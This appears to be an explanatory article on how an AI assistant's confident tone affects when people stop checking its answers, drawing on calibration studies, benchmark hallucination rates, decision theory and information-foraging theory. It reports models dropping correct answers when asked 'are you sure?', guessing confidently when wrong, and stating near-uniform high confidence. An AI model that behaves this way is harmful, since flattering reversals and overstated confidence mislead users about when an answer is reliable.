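# How an AI assistant's confidence affects when people stop checking

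## What counts as checking, and how does an assistant convey confidence?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions in ordinary prose. Readers must then decide, consciously or not, whether to rely on an answer or look further. Checking, or verification, means looking for evidence on whether an answer is right before relying on it. The stopping point is when a person ends the search for information and settles on an answer, an action or "I don't know". An assistant gives a finished answer, whereas a search engine traditionally returned a list of pages from which the reader had to work one out. Researchers in psychology, information science and human–computer interaction want to know whether a finished answer that sounds sure makes people stop sooner, and whether stopping then is a mistake. It is not necessarily a mistake, since the answer may well be right and checking takes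 time.

A person who takes a tablet for high blood pressure asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. The assistant replies in three fluent paragraphs, saying that occasional use is usually fine, explaining how the two drugs interact, and listing the symptoms to watch for. Real answers are about that long. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers 3,481 of the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results for medical questions, which averaged 283 words. Most cited sources, 8.5 on average, but 327 cited none.

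### What the user can do next

The reader of the three paragraphs can accept them, ask "are you sure?", click a cited link, ask another chatbot, run a separate search, or suspend judgment, which means declining to give an answer because one does not know enough. These actions differ in effort, but how well they expose an error depends on where the new information comes from. A source is independent if its errors are unrelated to those of the assistant that gave the answer. Independence comes in degrees, and the table is ordered roughly from least to most independent.

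| Action | New information | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | None | Any error passes straight through |
| Leave the question open | None | A right answer goes unused |
| Ask the same assistant "are you sure?" | More text from the same system | It may repeat an error or drop a right answer |
| Ask another chatbot | Text from a different system | Both systems may make the same error |
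| Click a cited link | A page that the assistant picked | The page may be wrong, or a poor choice |
| Run a separate search | Pages that the user picks | The results may include another AI summary, or the page the assistant used |

The order of the other chatbot and the cited link is debatable. Opening the link lets the user see whether the page supports the assistant's claim, but the assistant chose that page. Another chatbot's answer doesn't depend on that choice, but AI systems can share errors, as a later section describes. For the blood-pressure tablet, the leaflet in the packet or a pharmacist is a better check than anything in the table, because both are independent of the chatbot.

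Asking the same assistant again is weak evidence, because a reply to "are you sure?" is informative only if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which got 119 right. Tran then asked for each answer again, with an instruction to change it only if sure of an error. The model corrected none of its 81 wrong answers and repeated 67 of them in identical form, while 114 of the 119 right answers stayed right. Hearing the same answer twice therefore raises the chance that it is right from about 60% to 63% at best (114 out of 114 plus 67). Pushing harder, with a bare "I think that's wrong", made things worse, correcting 12 wrong answers but overturning 71 right ones.

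Starting a fresh chat also repaired none of the 81 errors, but that result deserves less weight. Tran set the model to always pick its most likely next word, which almost guarantees the same reply to the same question, whereas commercial assistants usually add some randomness. Across four models, a sentence retrieved from an outside source fixed 67% to 76% of the persistent errors when it contained the right answer, and at most 12% when it didn't.

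Larger models vary in how they respond to being questioned. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four of them 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave up 72 of its 133 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave up 2 of its 169 right answers and corrected 7 of its 31 wrong ones. A change of answer was therefore a fair sign of an error from Gemini 3 Pro but meant little from GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact figures will have changed, but users still can't tell from the screen which kind of system is replying. These models also had no web access. An assistant that responds to "Are you sure?" with a new web search brings in new information, so asking the question is then more like clicking a cited link.

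### The channels of confidence

Expressed confidence is how sure an answer seems, whether through numbers, wording or tone. People disagree about what even a stated percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users mock-ups of an answer about a medicine's side effects, marked "high" or "low" confidence, or 85% or 30%. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that rested on the cited source, and several switched between readings within one interview. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not have to. A study of eight people cannot show how common that reading is, but anyone who shares it has a reason to stop checking when confidence is high.

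Wording is the second way an assistant conveys confidence. Hedges such as "I think" or "this may depend" lower expressed confidence, and "certainly" raises it. Plain statements also convey confidence. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which readers took unhedged sentences as confident assertions. By that standard, the three paragraphs about ibuprofen sound confident even though they never mention certainty.

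An assistant also conveys confidence indirectly, through fluency (how easily a text is read and understood), length, detail, layout, citations and warmth. Some of these cues shift people's beliefs without helping them judge whether an answer is right. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which used models that are now old, longer explanations raised readers' confidence in an answer but left them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people's ratings of AI responses. Longer responses seemed more factual and informative, but the density of information in them had almost no association with how factual they seemed. This finding is correlational, and longer answers may contain more facts.

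A citation can both signal authority and lead the user to evidence, but answers often invoke authority without linking to a source. "Guidelines advise", for example, gives the ibuprofen user nothing to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations in which the user replied to a checkable answer. Their software found language that invoked research, experts or reports in 31.9% of the answers and a written web address in 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, because a small audit by hand suggested that about a third of the detected authority phrases were false alarms. The second may be too low, because saved conversations can lack links that the user saw on the screen.

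Changing one cue can also change another, which complicates experiments. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), making a chatbot's answers warmer didn't change their length but did make them easier to read. An experiment on warmth can therefore partly measure the effect of fluency.

### Reliance, trust and targeted checking

Reliance is the act of using an assistant's answer, whereas trust is an attitude towards the assistant. Someone who distrusts chatbots can still rely on one, for instance when the pharmacy is closed. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. By these definitions, a person who accepts a right answer without checking it has made neither error, even if failing to check is a careless habit.

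Calibration is the match between how confident an assistant says it is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant marks a hundred answers "80% sure", about eighty of them will be correct, but the user can't tell from the marking which ones.

Targeted checking means checking more often when the assistant is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 30. A random 30 would include about 3 of the wrong answers. A user with some sense of where the assistant fails might check 8 wrong answers and 22 right ones. A design that makes people check more of everything also reduces overreliance, but most of the extra checking goes to answers that were right, so a rise in checking is not by itself an improvement.

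### What studies measure

Most experiments on reliance do not observe checking. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 of these experiments. Sixteen measured the accuracy of the final decision. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice. Eight reported the switch fraction, which is the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice.

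Agreeing with an assistant doesn't prove that a person didn't check its answer. They may have trusted it without checking, already believed the same thing, looked the matter up and found the assistant right, or consulted an unreliable page that supported a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants who saw an answer without sources or explanation agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and only 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers attribute this to the wrong answers seeming more plausible on these questions, so part of that agreement probably reflects what people would have said unaided.

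The switch fraction accounts for prior belief because people answer before they see the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance to the advice. Someone who first says 40, sees 60 and ends at 55 has a weight of 0.75. Twenty of the 22 studies used this two-step procedure. It is less suited to studying when people stop checking, because in ordinary use people usually see the assistant's answer before committing to their own. The switch fraction also doesn't distinguish a person who switches after reading a medical leaflet from one who switches on the assistant's word.

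Records of behaviour come closer to measuring checking, but each kind captures only part of it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) logged how 12 students handled the references in answers from nine assistants. Even for the assistant with the most activity, the click rate was about 12%. But people can also check an answer without clicking its references. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to record every page that 199 people opened while they answered six questions with a chatbot's help. Only 1% of the ordinary websites they visited were links the chatbot had supplied, so a count of citation clicks would have missed nearly all of that activity. The set-up did encourage searching, with a "Web Search" button next to the chatbot, so the 1% may not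 apply to daily life. In the same experiment, the number of ordinary websites a person opened had no clear association with whether that person agreed with the chatbot, so neither measure should be used to infer the other.

Conversation logs have the opposite problem, because they miss checks made outside the conversation. Biswas and Lin counted a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as challenging if the user disputed the answer, and as accepting if the user carried on. Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of replies. A user who consulted a pharmacist's website in another tab and came back satisfied would be counted as accepting. Long pauses are also ambiguous, since the user may be searching, reading slowly or taking a break.

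Self-report is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least dependable. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of respondents ticked factual content as something they always verify. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, 14 said they always verified responses. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the figures don't contradict each other, but such a wide gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. The survey by Warren and colleagues is more useful for showing which kinds of checks people say they make. Looking online and reviewing the assistant's sources were among the most common, while asking the assistant how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common. If those reports are accurate, people already favour the more independent checks when they check.

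### Three effects to keep apart

Suppose the person with the blood-pressure tablet stops after the three paragraphs. Any answer might have ended the search, this one might have ended it because it sounded sure, or this person may never check anything. Each possibility calls for a different comparison. Researchers can isolate the effect of having an answer by comparing people who receive an AI answer with people who receive none. They can isolate the effect of how the answer sounds by keeping the claim fixed and varying the delivery, as Yazan and colleagues did when they had a chatbot rewrite neutral answers in a warm style. They can see the effect of who the user is when different people face the same answers and some check far more than others.

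Studies often don't separate these effects. If people using a chatbot open fewer pages than people using a search engine, confident wording may not be the reason, because the chatbot also gave them a ready answer and the search engine did not. And if people chose which tool to use, the two groups may already have had different habits.

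## When is an answer worth checking?

A person who stops checking makes a mistake only if another check would have been worth the effort. That should be judged by what the person could have known at the time. Accepting an answer about a shop's opening hours may be sensible even if the answer turns out to be wrong, whereas someone who accepts an answer about a medicine may be taking a foolish risk even if it turns out to be right.

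### The value of one check

Let p be the chance that the answer is right, d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss from acting on an error, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. A check helps when the answer is wrong and the check exposes it, which has a probability of (1 − p) × d, and it then saves L. A check therefore pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a hardware shop opens on Sundays, and the assistant says yes. Such answers are right 90% of the time, and a wrong one wastes 20 minutes on a trip. Looking at the shop's website takes one minute but exposes only 80% of errors, since the site is sometimes out of date. Checking saves an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes, so the user should check. Checking breaks even when the answer has a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong,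 or a probability p = 0.9375 of being right. If p is higher, the user should just go to the shop.

The value of d depends heavily on how independent the check is, and a check with a d of zero is worth nothing regardless of the stakes. Asking the same assistant "are you sure?" takes seconds, but it corrected no errors in Tran's test of a small model.

A check can also make someone drop a right answer, which the simple formula ignores. If this happens to a share f of right answers and the loss is M each time, the value of the check falls by p × f × M. When Saadat and Nemzer asked GPT-5.2 whether it was sure, f was about 0.54. A user who accepted every new answer it gave would lose far more than they gained from the few corrections.

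The stakes can outweigh a very good record. Someone who would give up ten hours to avoid a bad drug interaction has an L of 600 minutes, so even at p = 0.99 a check with the same d is worth 4.8 minutes. (Whether people really do search more when more is at stake is an empirical question for a later section.)

### What a confident tone is worth

A confident tone should change the decision whether to check only if it changes p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the size of that change. The odds that a confident answer is right equal the odds before considering its tone, multiplied by the ratio of the share of right answers that sound confident to the share of wrong answers that do. If right and wrong answers sound confident equally often, the ratio is 1 and the tone carries no information about whether the answer is right.

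In the shop example, the odds start at 9 to 1. The table compares two assistants that both sound confident in 95% of their right answers.

| Wrong answers that sound confident | p after a confident answer | Value of a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.905 | 1.5 minutes | Check |
| 30% | 0.966 | 0.5 minutes | Stop |

In the top row, confident right answers make up 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of all answers and confident wrong ones 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090, so p is 0.855 ÷ 0.945, or about 0.905. That is barely higher than the 0.90 accuracy of all answers. In the bottom row, confident wrong answers fall to 0.030, p rises to about 0.966, and a one-minute check is no longer worthwhile. Under these assumptions, a confident tone justifies not checking only if fewer than 57% of wrong answers have it.

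Hedging is informative in the same way. When the assistant in the bottom row hedges, its answer is right only 39% of the time, and a check is worth almost ten minutes. A hedged answer from the assistant in the top row is still right 82% of the time.

People who stop checking sooner after a confident answer are not necessarily making a mistake. If the assistant rarely sounds sure when it is wrong, its confidence is good evidence that the answer is right. The same answer in the same tone would not justify stopping if it came from an assistant that often sounds sure when it is wrong, and people can't tell from the answer alone which kind of assistant they are using.

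### Free information and costly information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known argument for always looking further. He proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

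The proof is short. A person who decides now must pick one action to cover every result that a check might have produced. A person who checks first can pick the best action for each result, and is still free to pick the same action every time. Writing e for a possible result of the check and a for an action:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a given e)

The left side is the average value when the agent chooses the best action after seeing each result, and the right side is the highest average value it can get by choosing one action beforehand. The left side can't be smaller, and it is larger whenever some possible result would change the choice. In the shop example, going to the shop without checking loses 2 minutes on average (0.10 × 20). If checking the website took no time, the average loss would fall to 0.4 minutes, because the check would miss only a fifth of the errors.

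Good's agent maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, spends no time or effort looking, and doesn't change the outcome by looking. Even then, the guarantee that looking won't hurt holds only on average, and a particular check can still mislead. Real people also misread evidence. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who believes GPT-5.2 every time it reverses an answer under questioning. An ideal agent would know how often the model abandons right answers this way and would give its reversals little weight, so questioning it could not hurt that agent on average.

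The guarantee no longer holds once looking has a downside. Wheeler describes a received view among Bayesians that learning has a hidden downside in every supposed exception to Good's principle. Once that downside is counted, on this account, the agent must weigh the quality of a choice against the resources needed to make it. The two sides of the checking formula represent the same trade-off. Even a single click takes some attention, so Good's theorem doesn't give anyone a reason to check everything.

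The formula leaves out the benefit of having better beliefs. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) distinguishes this epistemic value of evidence from its pragmatic value, which comes from better decisions. For example, a student who wants to understand drug interactions has a reason to read on even when no decision depends on it.

### When to stop after several checks

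A search often involves more than one check, and the general method for deciding when to stop comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician who developed sequential testing during the Second World War. In Wald's test, an investigator starts by setting an upper and a lower boundary for the odds on a hypothesis. After each observation, the investigator updates the odds, accepts the hypothesis if they cross the upper boundary, rejects it if they cross the lower one, and otherwise makes another observation. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, in the standard case of two precise hypotheses and independent observations of the same kind, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

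Suppose the shop's opening hours also appear on several independent websites, each of which confirms a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A confirmation then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4, and a contradiction divides them by 4. The user decides to accept the answer once the odds reach 99 to 1 and to reject it once they fall to 1 to 5. If the odds start at 9 to 1, two confirmations in a row raise them to 144 to 1, and the user stops checking and accepts the answer. Three contradictions in a row lower them to about 1 to 7, and the user stops and rejects it. One confirmation and one contradiction cancel out, leaving the odds at 9 to 1.

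This scheme can treat a confident tone as one more observation. If an assistant sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the user starts the search with odds of 28.5 to 1 that a confident answer is right, and one confirming website is enough. If it sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the odds start at 9.5 to 1, and the user still needs two confirming websites, so stopping after one would be premature.

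The boundaries move farther apart when an error would cause a bigger loss, and closer together when each check takes more effort. (The marginal value theorem in information-foraging theory gives a related rule for when to leave one source for another.) Five websites that copied the same listing count as only one observation because they aren't independent. The one-check formula is a shortcut, and it can undervalue a first check that wouldn't be worthwhile by itself but might lead to a decisive second one.

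### How often leading models guess

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how often real assistants sound sure when they are wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, comes closest to measuring this continuously, with a benchmark described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark consists of short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and business, written so that only an expert would know the answer. The models had no web access and were told to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. A grading model then marked each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

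The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it failed to give the correct one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had then released only to selected users. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer models guessed even more often, with rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for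 the models' maximum effort settings, and the Google figures are for high effort.

A user would rather know how likely an answer is to be right when the model gives one. The October scores allow an estimate of this for three of the models. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which implies an accuracy of about 65% for Claude Opus 5.5. The last column leaves out partial answers.

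| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Questions answered wrongly | Chance that a given answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 79% |

With the costs in the shop example, Argon's answers are not worth checking, Carbon's barely are, and Opus 5.5's clearly are. Opus 5.5 still answers the most questions correctly. A low guessing rate also has a drawback. Argon gives no full answer to about half of the questions, and the user has to search for each of those anyway.

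Everyday questions are much easier than the ones in this test, and most assistants can search the web, so ordinary answers are probably right far more often than the table implies. But the test tells models that no answer is better than a wrong one. Few users say this, and without that instruction models may guess more. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much models differ than of how often any of them misleads people in daily use.

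### Does stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

Researchers can also ask a model for the percentage chance that each answer is right, then compare it with the results. Calibration (whether the percentages match how often the answers are right) and discrimination (whether right answers get higher percentages than wrong ones) both matter, but discrimination is more useful for deciding when to stop checking. Users can learn to adjust for an assistant that is always 15 points too confident, but one that gives every answer 90% doesn't help them choose which to check.

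GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, came close to giving all its answers the same high confidence, whether they were right or wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, found that the model stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. In the audit's buried-evidence condition, the model gave 123 answers a confidence of 60 or more. Within that group, it gave 90 or above to 96 of the 97 right answers and 22 of the 26 wrong ones (85%), which is very near the top row of the earlier table. Knowing that one of these answers had a confidence of 90 or above would raise the chance that it was right from 79% to 81%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely in the same audit and was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean.

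An AI model's stated confidence can be higher when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging which text a teenager had written. The models tended to treat a passage's style as a clue to its author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no correlation with being right or was higher on the wrong answers. With three of those models, a company that sent only low-confidence answers to human reviewers would have sent the ones more likely to be right. This was one unusual task, well suited to fooling a model that relies on style, so the result doesn't show that such reversals are common.

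Other results are more encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes. Two models did better than the human tester, although newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident.

An overconfident model can also give useful information about which problems it is more likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then put a probability on each. The probabilities were far too high, but more often than not the model gave higher probabilities to the problems it went on to resolve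 than to the ones it didn't, so its ranking held some information.

All of these studies used confidence percentages that researchers had asked for. Most answers don't include a percentage, so users have to judge them by their wording, which may distinguish right answers from wrong ones better or worse than the percentages do.

### Should people check less as assistants improve?

As p rises and everything else stays the same, the value of a check falls in proportion to the error rate. At p = 0.99, looking at the shop's website saves about ten seconds on average but still takes a minute. It would be worthwhile only if an error wasted more than 125 minutes. At this point, a fallible check can also make the user less accurate. If the website leads the user to reject 2% of the assistant's right answers, the user loses about 20 right answers in every thousand and corrects 8 wrong ones, so a person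 who defers to the assistant will be right more often than one who checks and believes the website.

Assistants have improved quickly. When the original AA-Omniscience benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best accuracy that Jackson and colleagues recorded was 39%. The best score listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 68%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing the two versions directly, but easier questions probably don't explain the gain, since the company removed the ones that models had mastered and most models score lower on the new set. Guessing has also fallen, though less steadily. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On the new questions, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

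Checking less is often the right response to a better assistant, so people who check less over time aren't necessarily being careless. The usual objection is that the remaining errors become rarer, harder to notice and possibly more serious. These three changes have different effects on whether an answer is worth checking.

When errors are rare, checking is less valuable, but users also get too little experience to estimate p. Errors usually cluster, and someone who sees one in a hundred answers will be slow to find out where. An assistant that is right 99% of the time overall could be right 99.9% of the time on nine-tenths of a user's questions and 91% of the time on the rest. In the shop example, checking an answer in the weaker tenth is worth about 1.4 minutes, so never checking would be a mistake only for those questions. Real models are uneven in this way. Jackson and colleagues found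 that the leading models in their six subject areas came from three different companies, so a good record in one subject is weak evidence about another.

When errors are harder to notice, the case for an outside check is stronger because readers are less likely to spot them on their own. But if the errors are also harder for that check to catch, d falls and a quick look becomes less worthwhile. For example, a pharmacist might catch a subtle error about a drug interaction that a glance at a search page would miss. In such cases, fewer but better checks would make more sense than many quick ones.

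The strongest reason to keep checking a more accurate assistant is that people who have come to trust it may give it more important questions. If p, the chance that an answer is right, rises from 0.90 to 0.99 while the typical loss from a wrong answer grows from 20 minutes to 200, a check is still worth 1.6 minutes. Whether the stakes grow that fast will vary from person to person, and someone who keeps asking about shop hours can reasonably stop looking them up.

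## What does information-foraging theory predict?

Information-foraging theory tries to predict when people will stop searching, rather than when they should, by assuming that they look for information roughly as animals look for food. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, took the mathematics from biologists who study how animals divide their time among feeding places.

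The central quantity is the rate of gain, which is the useful information a person collects divided by the total time spent, including time moving between sources. Pirolli and Card used the maximum rate to determine which habits would work well in a given environment. They did not claim that people calculate this rate or reach its maximum, and they accepted that people often satisfice, meaning that they take the first option that meets a set standard.

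### Patches and scent

A patch is a place where useful information is clustered, such as a website, a folder or a long article. Readers usually gain information from a patch more slowly over time, because they find the obvious material first and later passages repeat it. Moving to another patch takes travel time, which on the web is the time spent going back to the results, choosing a link and finding the relevant part of the new page.

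Before opening a page, people have to guess what it contains. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, used the term information scent for the cues that suggest a page's value beforehand, such as the words of a link. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, described a program that simulates a web user and scores each link's scent by how strongly its words are associated, in a large body of text, with the words of the user's goal. For someone seeking medical treatments for cancer, a link containing "patient" and "dose" scores well because those words often appear near "medical". Fu and Pirolli compared the program with eight web sessions that Card, Pirolli and colleagues had recorded in detail, and a later version with data from 74 users. The program predicted well which pages people visited and when they gave up on a site. The score measures only how relevant a link seems, so a link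 to a false page about cancer treatment can score as high as a link to a true one.

### The marginal value theorem

In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov worked out when a forager should leave a patch. Let g(t) be the gain after t minutes in a patch and τ the travel time to the next one. If all patches are alike, each round takes t + τ minutes and yields g(t), so the long-run rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

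Staying a moment longer raises this average as long as the current rate of gain, g′(t), is above it, just as a student's average mark rises whenever the next mark is higher than the average. Once the current rate drops below the average, staying lowers it. The best moment to leave, t*, is therefore when the two are equal:

g′(t*) = g(t*) / (t* + τ)

According to the marginal value theorem, if patches differ, a forager should leave each one when its current rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole environment, including travel time.

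As an example, take a set of websites that each hold 10 units of useful information, with g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/2)). A reader collects 3.9 units in the first minute, 2.4 in the second and 1.4 in the third. The current rate is 5e^(−t/2), and putting it into the condition above gives

e^(t/2) = 1 + (t + τ)/2

Solving this numerically for two travel times gives the following results.

| Travel time | Best time to leave | Units collected per site | Average rate |
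|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.7 minutes | 5.8 | 2.1 per minute |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 8.1 | 1.0 per minute |

When a fresh site is only a minute away, the reader should leave more than 40% of each site's information behind, so abandoning a page half-read is not necessarily careless. The reader should also leave earlier when information comes in faster. If the same 10 units came in twice as fast, a reader one minute from the next site should leave after 1.1 minutes instead of 1.7. Pirolli and Card made the same point about sorting documents by relevance, which would let people collect more information per minute while spending less time on each group of documents.

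### What changes when one answer comes first

An assistant's answer delivers most of the apparent gain in the time it takes to read three paragraphs. The marginal value theorem therefore predicts that the reader will soon leave the answer. Whether they then open another source or stop searching depends on how much they think is left to find and what else they could do with their time.

Extending the worked example shows this. Suppose a website is one minute away and the reader's time is otherwise worth 1 unit per minute. The site yields information at the same pace as before, but the total now depends on how much the answer didn't cover.

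| Value left to find | Best rate from one more site | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 2.1 per minute | Search |
| 6 units | 1.3 per minute | Search |
| 2 units | 0.4 per minute | Stop |

The break-even point is about 4.7 units. If the answer has covered all but 2 units, the reader should stop. If an error or important omission leaves 6 units, a reader who believes that only 2 remain will stop too early. According to the theory, a confident answer shortens the search by lowering the reader's estimate of the remaining value, which it can do without changing the actual value. The shorter search is a mistake only when that estimate is wrong.

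Assistants also cut travel time, because asking another question takes seconds. The theorem then predicts more searches with less reading in each. An experiment on news search, *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), found roughly this pattern. Readers who got AI answers made 29.4% more searches than the control group but read 18.2% less from articles per search. The share of searches that led straight to another search rose from 10.4% to 21.6%.

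However, the answers did not make people more likely to leave, as about 21% of searches ended the session in both groups. News readers may have wanted more news, whereas someone asking about a tablet wants one question answered. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports from browsing records that people ended their sessions more often after pages with an AI Overview, but the searches that produced an overview may have been of a different kind. Foraging theory is compatible with both results, since an answer makes the next search easier but also less valuable. The theory doesn't predict which effect will be larger unless we can measure how much people think is left to find.

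### Trust in place of scent

Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, asked how the theory would have to change for chatbots. Their paper is a thought experiment that compares two imaginary people learning about mutual funds, one with a search engine and one with ChatGPT. It offers five sets of hypotheses but no data to test them.

Telling a chatbot what one wants takes more work than typing it into a search box. A conversation is one patch that keeps growing, whereas the web is a collection of separate patches. Information scattered over several replies is harder to collect, partly because repeating a prompt may not produce the same answer.

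Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that chatbot users can't see the alternatives, so they don't know what they give up by accepting an answer. This makes it hard to use the marginal value theorem to predict when they will stop, because a forager who doesn't know the rate of gain elsewhere can't compare it with the current one. A page of search results gives at least a rough idea of the alternatives. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI search, in which different systems may give structurally different answers to the same query without the user knowing. The problem is probably less severe than it was in 2024, since many answers now include links, but the assistant chooses which pages to link.

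Their last hypothesis is that trust takes the place of scent. Before typing a question, the user has no link to judge and relies on an expectation based on reputation and past experience. That expectation and the potential consequences of a mistake then influence how much effort the user puts into judging accuracy. Scent varies from link to link, but if this hypothesis is right, general trust in an assistant may carry over from subjects where the assistant is strong to ones where it is weak.

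### When the assistant does the searching

In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue that foraging is no longer the right comparison. In their view, people who use generative AI are more like farmers. They plant a prompt, ask for more detail, trim the result and weed out errors, so their work shifts from moving between sources to shaping and correcting a text. This argument also rests on an analogy, although it draws on published studies of how people use these tools.

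The analogy is most useful for agents, AI systems that carry out many searches on their own. Azzopardi and Roegiest point out that returns still diminish as an agent searches, but the user can do something else in the meantime. An agent can therefore reasonably continue long after a person would have given up. The agent also determines when to stop looking through sources, leaving the user to decide only whether to look beyond the finished report.

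A user reading the report can't easily tell whether the agent stopped too soon. *DRNOISE* (2026) models research by separating the evidence that exists from the refutations an agent finds and uses before it answers. A false claim can survive just because the agent stopped searching before it reached the record that disproves it.

Agents don't reliably stop searching at a sensible point. According to *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026), they sometimes quit because they underestimate what more evidence would add, and sometimes continue when nothing useful is left. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents seldom acted on their own judgments that the evidence was useless. When researchers told them their budget and then doubled it, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, made about twice as many calls to a failing source,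 and succeeded no more often. Several of the agents were built on small open models, so leading systems may do better. But a report based on sixteen searches is not necessarily better supported than one based on eight, and a user who takes a long list of searches as a sign of thoroughness could stop checking for a bad reason.

An agent could also hand the decision back to the human. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent that lacks a piece of information. The agent's best policy is to search until a set number of attempts have failed and then ask the human. If the penalty for asking is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

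### How people depart from the optimal rule

The theorem assumes a well-informed forager. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* criticises the basic patch model for simplifications like this. The model's forager has complete information and chooses a leaving time that doesn't depend on what happens in the patch, whereas real foragers have to learn about a patch by searching it.

In *Patch leaving in humans*, Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008) had 100 people play a 45-minute computer game in which they earned money by catching fish at a series of ponds. Fish surfaced less often as a pond emptied, and moving to a new pond took 15 or 25 seconds. Because the researchers had set these conditions, they could calculate the best policy.

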